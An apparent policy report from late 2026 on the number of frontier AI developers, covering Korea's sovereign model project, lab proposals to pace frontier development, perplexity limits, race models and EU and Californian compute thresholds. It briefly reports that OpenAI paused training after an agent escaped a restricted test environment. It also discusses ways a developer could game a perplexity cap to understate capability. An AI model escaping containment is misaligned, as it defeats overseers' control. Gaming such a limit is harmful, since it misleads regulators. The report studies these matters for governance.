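Ergo matters to companies like Harvey even if they never use it, because their independence depends on the second-best base model they could switch to. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, a company that builds on Kimi K3.1 Pro could move to Ergo, and its base would be six months behind the frontier instead of three. That might still meet a six-month cut-off and would meet a nine-month one. Other Chinese models may be closer to Kimi in quality, but they would be little help if the Chinese or American government blocked the supply of Chinese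 models.

### The natural-monopoly argument

In 2023 some economists expected the frontier to shrink to one or a few companies. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. They wrote that a developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model but very little to serve each additional customer. They also argued that one company can make several related models more cheaply than several companies can, that being first is a large advantage, and that data, chips and talent are scarce. They still expected intense competition behind the frontier.

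The argument depends on how training costs compare with running costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs each developer $3 billion a year and running models for all customers costs $1 billion. One developer would spend $4 billion to serve everyone. Two would together spend $7 billion, 75% more, because both must pay for training. If running the models costs $30 billion instead, the totals are $33 billion and $36 billion, so the second developer adds only 9% to the total cost.

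Running models turned out to be expensive. Harvey's bills for tokens exceeded its revenue, and Anthropic cited a shortage of computing power as a reason for cutting off Windsurf's access to its models. A developer that runs out of chips cannot take over the whole market, however good its model is. The customers it cannot serve go to competitors, who can use the revenue to train their own models.

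The advantage of being first also faded. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A customer who waits about three months can now often get an equally good model from another company.

Other parts of the forecast held up well. The frontier still has only a handful of developers, and Vipra and Korinek had allowed for either one or a few. Competition behind the frontier is intense, as they expected. They also worried that developers would expand into their customers' businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell coding agents, and SpaceX has bought Cursor.

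Chip ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Several frontier developers can therefore depend on renting capacity from the same few companies, and counting model developers does not capture this dependence.

Vipra and Korinek did not think more competition was always better for safety. A monopolist may take more account of the harm its models could do, while competitors may rush out releases. But when many users depend on one model, its failure hurts them all, and a very large company may gain influence over its regulators.

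### State-backed builders

Governments may pay for models that no company would find profitable. Kan and colleagues call South Korea the clear leader in such efforts. Its motive resembles a company's fear of hold-up. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government decide who can use the most capable American models, and the government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. Open weights only partly reduce this risk, since their developers can tighten the licence or stop publishing.

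The Korean government launched its national foundation model project in June 2025. The project aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The government ran it as a tournament, in which it gave five chosen teams chips, data and money for researchers, and eliminated some teams after each round. The total budget was about $350 million.

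For a model to count as Korean, officials required at least that the team train it from random starting weights. A team could use published designs and tools, but not another developer's trained weights. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the science ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, part of the country's best-known internet company, under this rule in January 2026. Naver Cloud's model processed images and sound with components taken from Alibaba's Qwen models.

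Naver said it had its own version and had made little use of Qwen's, but the ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after judging had begun, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation*. In June, Naver (2026) described an image component it had trained from random weights. Naver would probably have passed the test of independence used for the companies above, because losing Qwen would have delayed it only briefly. The Korean rule is stricter about where weights come from. It is also easier to check, because experts can look for borrowed weights in a team's training logs but have to guess what a team could do after a cut-off.

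LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage remain in Korea's sovereign model project, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The government also plans a separate project, due to begin in March, to build a frontier model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models. It would invest 4.7 trillion won, most of it for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and require participating companies to match the money (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

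One objection from critics is that the government may not be good at picking winners. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government eliminated Motif in August, although Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, and experts and users awarded the rest. Kan and colleagues complain that the user tests were not blind and that the experts' criteria, such as "ecosystem impact", favoured large companies. They fear that Motif may have to leave the country to find money and chips.

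The ministry defended itself by saying that Motif's model was less useful in practice. That is possible, since a developer can tune a model to a benchmark. But Artificial Analysis checked for this at the ministry's request and found no sign of systematic memorisation, according to the Korean news report *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026).

A second objection is that the frontier keeps advancing. The foundation model project began as an attempt to reach it, and within about 15 months the government was planning another project for the same purpose. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told the Korea Times that companies and public agencies would choose a Korean frontier model over the existing project's models if one appeared, so paying for both may be wasteful. Nam reports that Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, had defended the existing project on Facebook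 in late September, arguing that industry also needs cheaper, specialised models. Bae is right that much work does not require a frontier model, but companies can already adapt open-weight models for such work, as Thomson Reuters did.

Korea would also still depend on foreign suppliers. It makes much of the memory in AI chips but has no processor that can compete with Nvidia's at scale. A sovereign model protects the country if an American developer withdraws its service, but much less if the US government restricts chip exports.

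The best argument for the programme is that it is cheap insurance. If Motif's $15 million is typical, a country can keep a team able to train a decent model for less than the price of a fighter jet. The model would be useful in an emergency and might help Korean buyers negotiate with foreign suppliers. This argument supports a modest programme and would have been a reason to keep Motif in it.

So far the programme has added developers that can train models without foreign weights, but none near the frontier. The three remaining teams were each at least ten points behind Motif on Artificial Analysis's index, and Motif ranked only tenth in the world. Kan and colleagues say a ten-point gap on the index has almost always meant a large jump in ability.

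The new project has a better chance, because with matching private money it could have about $7 billion. Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Under the generous assumption above, staying within six months of the leaders would take a seventh of that, or nearly $6 billion a year, which Korea could afford for about one year. To remain a frontier developer, it would need to keep finding similar sums, and larger ones as the leaders' budgets grew.

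## Agreeing to slow down: the labs' proposals of late 2026

In November and December 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to slow the development of frontier models. A lab that slows down alone gives up part of its lead, so each proposal needs other labs to join in, by law or by agreement. That becomes harder as the number of frontier developers grows, and a customer that starts developing its own frontier models adds to that number.

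### Three proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), addressed lawmakers and outlined five principles for legislation. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. The last principle, quoted in Ortutay's (2026) *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, is to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding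 improvements in safety and security".

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day, 30 November, and addressed it to other labs. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and which Microsoft had used to compare itself with OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

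Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which is equivalent to perplexity, and offered to work with other labs on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

| Proposal | What it asks | Of whom | How outsiders would see compliance |
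|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Risk assessments, tests, a waiting period and power to block models | Lawmakers, who would bind every frontier company | Licensed testers, and evaluators inside each company |
| Altman and Brockman | Agreed limits on ability, with safeguards shown before each step | Other frontier labs | Perplexity scores, with no checker named |
| Kaplan | Shared measures that make up for the weaknesses of loss | Other frontier labs | Figures that the labs publish |

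Anthropic has gone furthest on inspection. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says embedded evaluators from several organisations will verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. These include how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders could learn almost none of this from a released model.

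### What a perplexity limit would catch

OpenAI's scores let outsiders see a change that the company could have kept private. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the scores for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below its best score. At the new rate, it would take about four months, so a limit based on old data would come into force much sooner than its negotiators expected.

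Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models whose bases predicted text about equally well. GPT-4o scored 127 for general ability and o3 scored 149, apparently on Epoch AI's index. At the recent pace of the best models on that index, a gain of that size takes about 19 months. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Labs could also use the slowdown to find better training methods.

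Open-weight models provide an estimate of how much progress would continue under a cap. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among models with equally good bases, general ability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. A cap might therefore slow progress by at most half. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to closed models, especially if a cap gave labs a new reason to improve everything else.

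A lab could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity score would understate its capability. They still think a limit would do some good as part of a larger set of rules.

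The limit would also be inconsistent in how it treats companies that adapt other developers' models. Harvey trained Tenet only by reinforcement learning, which the measure doesn't capture, so a company like Harvey could make a model much more capable without getting any closer to the limit. Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on code, which lowers the kind of score OpenAI published, because OpenAI's test text came from its own codebase. A company like Cursor could therefore cross the limit without having trained a base model.

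### Who has agreed to what

| Developer | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proposed agreed limits and published its perplexity scores |
| Anthropic | Proposed legislation, published its loss curve and offered to collaborate |
| Microsoft | Published its own score and supported OpenAI's move towards transparency |
| Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI | Signed a September accord on oversight, before these proposals |
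| Chinese developers | None signed the September accord |

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia also signed the accord, a voluntary agreement with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord does not show whether a signatory would accept a limit on AI capability. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

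Employees have gone further than some of their employers. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these workers wanted the US government's help planning a slowdown. Their request does not commit Google or Meta to anything, but a lab may find it harder to refuse a slowdown if its researchers want one.

Labs that agree to hold back better products may break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to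 compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

Some safety agreements may still be legal despite these cases. Companies often set technical standards together, and agreeing on a common way to measure perplexity carries much less legal risk than jointly deciding to delay products. Adopting common limits "individually", as Kaplan describes, might also help, although a court could still infer an agreement if the labs had negotiated those limits beforehand. Amodei's route is legally safer because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but it is slower and requires Congress to pass the bill.

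Legal suspicion of these agreements is well founded, because a safety agreement, like a price cartel, works best with few members that can watch each other closely. If the leading labs released fewer models, their existing ones would also keep their value for longer. An outside inspector who could publish the evidence for a delay would make it easier to tell caution from profit-seeking.

### What Anthropic achieves alone

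Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Since GPT-4, no developer's lead on Epoch's index has lasted much longer than three months, so a six-week delay could erase nearly half of a lab's lead.

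The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group's model probably understates the effect slightly. The estimate is low because research continues during the delay. When the run begins, Anthropic can use what its researchers have learned and recover much of the lost time.

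The group expects more from Anthropic's other experiment, in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. Still, it makes sense that a waiting period would have more effect than a late training run, because only the waiting period slows the feedback from one generation of models to the next.

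Amodei hopes other labs will copy Anthropic. He says when recruits tell a rival they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the rival becomes more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that a lab that stays at the front to set an example also pushes others to build faster. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Its leaders now argue that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind.

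American labs could not slow down for long by themselves. Amodei says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one, led by the United States and China, that would cap the FLOP used in training and track chips to verify compliance. Amodei also wants to negotiate with China, but rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

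### Why the number of parties matters

If every party to an agreement checks every other, n parties form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 10 pairs for five parties and 45 for ten. If each party has a 5% chance of breaking the agreement over some period, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 23% with five parties and 40% with ten.

A central inspector makes the first problem much smaller, because ten parties then need ten inspections instead of 45. Amodei's evaluators have this advantage over an agreement that labs police themselves. Each inspection is still difficult. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that inspectors can physically examine aircraft and enrichment plants, while labs train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

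A bigger flaw in the calculation of defections is that it assumes labs decide independently. A surprise release by a Chinese lab or a fall in share prices could tempt them all to leave at once. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a shock that makes every party leave, and otherwise each has about a 2% chance of leaving for its own reasons. Each party's total risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one defection falls to 13% with five parties and 21% with ten. The chance that all five leave rises from about three in ten million to 3%.

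One defection can also cause another, because a lab that would have kept its promise may break it once a rival has. The 5% figure is therefore only the risk before anyone has left, and it probably rises with the number of parties, since each has more rivals to worry about. A defection is less serious when the lab is well behind. If a lab nine months behind ignores a limit on the most capable models, the others have time to respond, whereas the leader could pass the limit immediately.

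These are reasons to prefer few frontier developers, but having fewer also concentrates power. Altman and Brockman themselves write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Three companies that controlled all the best models could dictate terms to customers and perhaps to governments. A fault in one model would also affect more users, as Vipra and Korinek warned. A common limit could make the faults in different labs' models more alike if it pushed all the labs towards the same training methods.

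The objection applies most strongly to an agreement that keeps newcomers out. It applies less to one that limits what anyone may build but lets anyone join, because companies behind the frontier can still compete on price and specialised work. A limit can also weaken the leaders by letting others catch up, which would spread power more widely and make the agreement harder to maintain.

### Two models of a race

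*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how the number of competitors affects safety when there is no agreement. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

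Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, so the second team overtakes whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/e, though it can be fully safe if Δ/e is greater than 1.

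More teams make the race closer, because the average gap in skill between the best and second-best of n teams is μ/(n + 1). If μ and e are both 1, the winner's average safety is 1/3 with two teams, 1/6 with five and 1/11 with ten, so the probability of disaster rises from 67% to 83% to 91%. These percentages depend on the chosen values and are not forecasts. With less enmity or larger differences in skill, the risk is much lower.

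Information increases the danger too. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the same method gives a safety level of μ/(ne), which is 1/2 with two teams and 1/5 with five. Teams are safer in this case because they can't see how close the race is. This makes OpenAI's decision to publish its scores look risky. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), accepted that the scores give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The model doesn't include agreements, and labs can hardly verify one without such information, so publishing is a gamble that an agreement will follow.

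In *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2020) disagree with treating the number of teams as given. They model an all-pay contest, in which every entrant pays for its research but only one wins. They conclude that the number of teams is unlikely ever to be very large, because teams that expect to lose stay out and only the most competitive enter. They propose taxing AI and using government purchasing to change what the teams compete for, which would reduce the prize and encourage cooperation.

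The small number of frontier developers fits Naudé and Dimitri's prediction better than it fits a model in which anyone can join the race. But both models assume that companies enter to win one enormous prize. Microsoft can justify building its own AI models partly because they make Copilot requests cheaper and improve its bargaining position with OpenAI, even if it never comes first. South Korea is paying for a model because it does not want to depend on foreign ones. Entrants like these may stay in a race they expect to lose, so the number of developers could grow more than Naudé and Dimitri's model implies. They may also have less reason to cut safety to finish first.

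### When a slowdown interrupts supply

When a lab holds back a model for safety, customers who planned to use it may build their own instead. This could increase the number of developers that an agreement has to cover.

One of Anthropic's measures affects customers directly. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its safety and security measures keep up. Its existing models remain on sale. The 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic's own research, and the late training run means customers will get a product later.

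A customer that misses an upgrade loses much less than one whose supply ends. In the invented example from the first section, building cost $40 million a year and was worth $35 million a year when the risk of losing supply was 25%. Building would make sense only if a delay cost the company more than another $5 million a year. Even then, the company could not build the model it was waiting for. It could adapt an open-weight model to its own work, but a customer that wants the best general model will usually buy it from another lab.

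The evidence that withholding access leads others to build their own models is suggestive at best. Developers became more interested in open models around the time Fable 5 was withdrawn, and South Korea's programme grew out of a similar worry about access. Cursor built Composer 2 after Anthropic cut off Windsurf, but it also wanted lower costs, and it built the model before OpenAI withheld Astra. Microsoft trained its largest model when its supply was more secure than ever. Anthropic's pause is too recent for a customer to have trained a model in response.

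Lost sales are probably a more immediate problem. Customers who leave a cautious lab bring revenue to its competitors, which can spend it on training. A joint slowdown would prevent this among the labs that took part, but it would strengthen two other reasons to build.

One is that a company's own model would stay useful for longer. If the company in the example had to replace its model every two years instead of every year, the yearly cost might fall from $40 million to about $20 million. Building would then be worth much more than it cost, even though the company trusted its supplier as much as before.

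The other is that developers behind the frontier would catch up. In May 2026 at least four organisations were within six months of the frontier on Epoch's index, and nine were within a year. If the leaders paused for six months while the rest kept their pace, all nine would be within six months, and the number of pairs of organisations that close to the frontier would rise from 6 to 36. This is an upper estimate, because followers learn from the leaders' published methods and outputs and would have less to learn from during a pause. But OpenAI expects open models to approach today's frontier, so a slowdown that excludes their developers would cover a shrinking share of the field.

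The opposite policy is to discourage building by making access more reliable. This has a precedent in nuclear diplomacy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan so that a country whose fuel supply fails for political reasons has less need to enrich its own. An AI lab could similarly guarantee its customers several years of access to its existing models and still be free to delay new ones. The guarantee would make customers less likely to lose access and give them more time to switch if they did.

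Apple shows that a very large company will accept dependence on a supplier when the terms are good. But this kind of guarantee would leave more customers dependent on a few labs, which is what critics of concentrated power fear. It also addresses only one motive for building models, the fear of being cut off. Cursor and Harvey had bills high enough to make building attractive even with a secure supply, so a lower price would probably have done more than a guarantee to keep them buying.

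## Who must be evaluated: the European and Californian rules

A law can bind a company that started out as a customer, whereas an agreement between labs binds only the labs that join it. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both assign safety duties based on the computing power used in training. Both count later training as well as the original run, so a buyer that modifies a model heavily enough can qualify as a developer under these laws without training a base model.

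### The European thresholds

The AI Act's duties for models fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. If Apple commissioned Google to train Cloud Pro, for example, Apple would still be the provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets these conditions but can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech, falls outside the rules.

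The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, because its abilities probably match those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as posing systemic risk.

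These rules still apply to a company that keeps its model to itself if it uses the model for work essential to a product or service it provides to others. The guidelines count such a model as being on the market. Otherwise the rules would give companies a reason to build their own models, as the sales tax does in Coase's example.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify how much a company must change someone else's model before the company counts as a provider. The European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses as an indicator whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The limit is relative because training a large model on a given amount of new text takes more computing than training a small one on the same text.

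Most new providers of this kind only have to document their own changes and the data they added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for such models. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive training by someone else will change the risk.

The rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computing it uses, but that provider already owes the duties.

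A company that modifies a model often won't know how much computing the original model took. The Commission's FAQ lists computing resources among the information providers give to regulators, but not among the information they must give to companies that build on their models. If the company cannot find or estimate the figure, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP when it does not.

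Oddly, these substitutes make it easier to become a provider by modifying a model that does not pose systemic risk than by modifying one that does. If Harvey's chips ran at the same rate as Meta's did on Llama 3 70B, training Tenet would have taken about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Without an estimate of the computing behind Kimi K3, Harvey would face a limit of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if K3 did not pose systemic risk, and would become a provider. If K3 did pose systemic risk, the limit would be a hundred times higher, and Harvey would be well below it. In practice, Harvey can probably estimate K3's computing roughly, which would put Tenet's training below a third of that amount.

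The guidelines are also stricter about reusing another developer's weights than about distillation. A company that starts from another developer's weights must count the computing used to train them toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A company that distils another model need not count the teacher's training, although it must count the computing used to generate any private training data. Cursor therefore has to count the computing Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Apple would not have to count the computing Google used to train Gemini if it used only Gemini's outputs, even though it may depend on Google at least as much as Cursor depended on Moonshot.

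The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could interpret the Act differently.

### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, mostly delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the thresholds for models. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The 10²⁵ compute threshold may still change, since reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

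CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports an amendment that now gives the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI models, sole responsibility for an AI system if the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. A company that buys its model does not get this single regulator. The difference is probably too small to make any company train its own model, but it slightly favours those that already do.

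### California's SB 53

California's threshold is ten times higher than Europe's. The law enacted in September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has more duties.

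The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* likewise describes the threshold as cumulative. The rule is less clear when two companies do the work. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵. The finished model has passed the threshold, but neither company has used that much computing itself.

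The definition of a frontier developer requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. This favours a narrow reading, in which each company counts only its own work. If the original developer's computing also counted, anyone who briefly fine-tuned a model already above 10²⁶ would become a frontier developer, which would be a strange result. The legislature also wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the narrow reading would let a company make large changes to a frontier model without taking on any obligations under the law.

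SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, explicitly addressed modifiers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This threshold was close to a third of 10²⁶, but it was fixed, whereas the European limit rises with the size of the original model.

| Who | Test | Main duties |
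|---|---|---|
| EU provider of a general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP, and generates language, images or video | Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content |
| EU provider of a model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Also model evaluations, including adversarial tests; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity |
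| Californian frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days; no false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Californian large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework, which it must follow; summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role; regular reports to the state on risks from internal use |

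Providers of open models are exempt from some of the European documentation duties only if the model poses no systemic risk and its licence has no commercial restrictions. Moonshot probably cannot use this exemption for Kimi K3, because larger companies need a separate agreement to sell access to the model as a service.

SB 53 could change soon. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. Federal law could also displace the state's rules. SB 53 provides for this only for incident reports, which a developer may make under an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved.

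### Composer 2.5 as a test case

Cursor said that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute budget went to additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the other 15% was Moonshot's work on Kimi K2.5, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot, or 17 times the European limit of one third.

The 85% may include work that the guidelines leave out, such as evaluations and failed experiments. But Cursor would fall below the one-third threshold only if about 94% of its computing did not count. The split for Composer 2 leads to the same answer. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) attributes a quarter of the computing to Moonshot and three quarters to Cursor, so Cursor had already used about three times as much as Moonshot.

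The absolute total is less certain. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 corresponds to about 30 trillion training tokens, at six operations per token for each of its 32 billion active parameters:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

With the 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Cursor added, training Composer 2.5 took about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total would be above 10²⁵ even if the estimate for Kimi were almost four times too high, and it would reach 10²⁶ only if that estimate were at least 2.6 times too low. Epoch's margin of error allows for errors of either size. The 85% is Cursor's own figure, and outsiders cannot check it.

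On the most likely numbers, Composer 2.5 exceeds both European thresholds and meets the one-third test, but does not reach the Californian threshold. Cursor's duties in Europe also depend on whether Composer is a general-purpose model. Composer resembles the narrow models the guidelines exclude because it specialises in coding, but the guidelines count code as text, programming includes many different tasks, and a model that started from Kimi can probably still answer questions on other subjects. Cursor could argue more convincingly that a coding model does not match the most advanced models in general ability, but it would have to notify the Commission and make that case.

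The planned successor's status would be clearer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced a much larger model, which the company was training from scratch with SpaceX's AI unit, using ten times as much total computing. That would be about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above California's threshold. Because the revenue test includes affiliates, SpaceX's purchase of Cursor also means that any frontier model the team produces comes from a large frontier developer.

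The other companies fall on different sides of these lines.

| Model | European provider? | Presumed systemic risk in Europe? | Californian frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | Yes, if it is general-purpose | Probably | Probably not |
| Harvey's Tenet | Probably not | A question for Moonshot | No, on the narrow reading |
| Thomson Reuters' Thomson | No | A question for Alibaba | No |
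| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | Yes, once it is on the market | Yes | Probably not |
| Apple's Cloud Pro | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

Thomson is the easiest to classify because its continued pretraining took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is below even the lowest substitute limit. Microsoft, which has the best claim of these companies to be a new frontier developer, may have no duties under SB 53 for its largest model. Cursor may have had the heaviest European duties for a model that was not close to the frontier in general ability. Both laws measure how much computing a developer used, which is easier to establish than how capable or independent it is.

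### The government evaluators

Under both laws, developers do much of the evaluation themselves. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it uses outside evaluators and disclose how far they were involved, but doesn't require a government test before release. In the United States and Britain, government specialists test models under voluntary agreements.

The American evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and later renegotiated their terms. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*,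 reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what a model can do.

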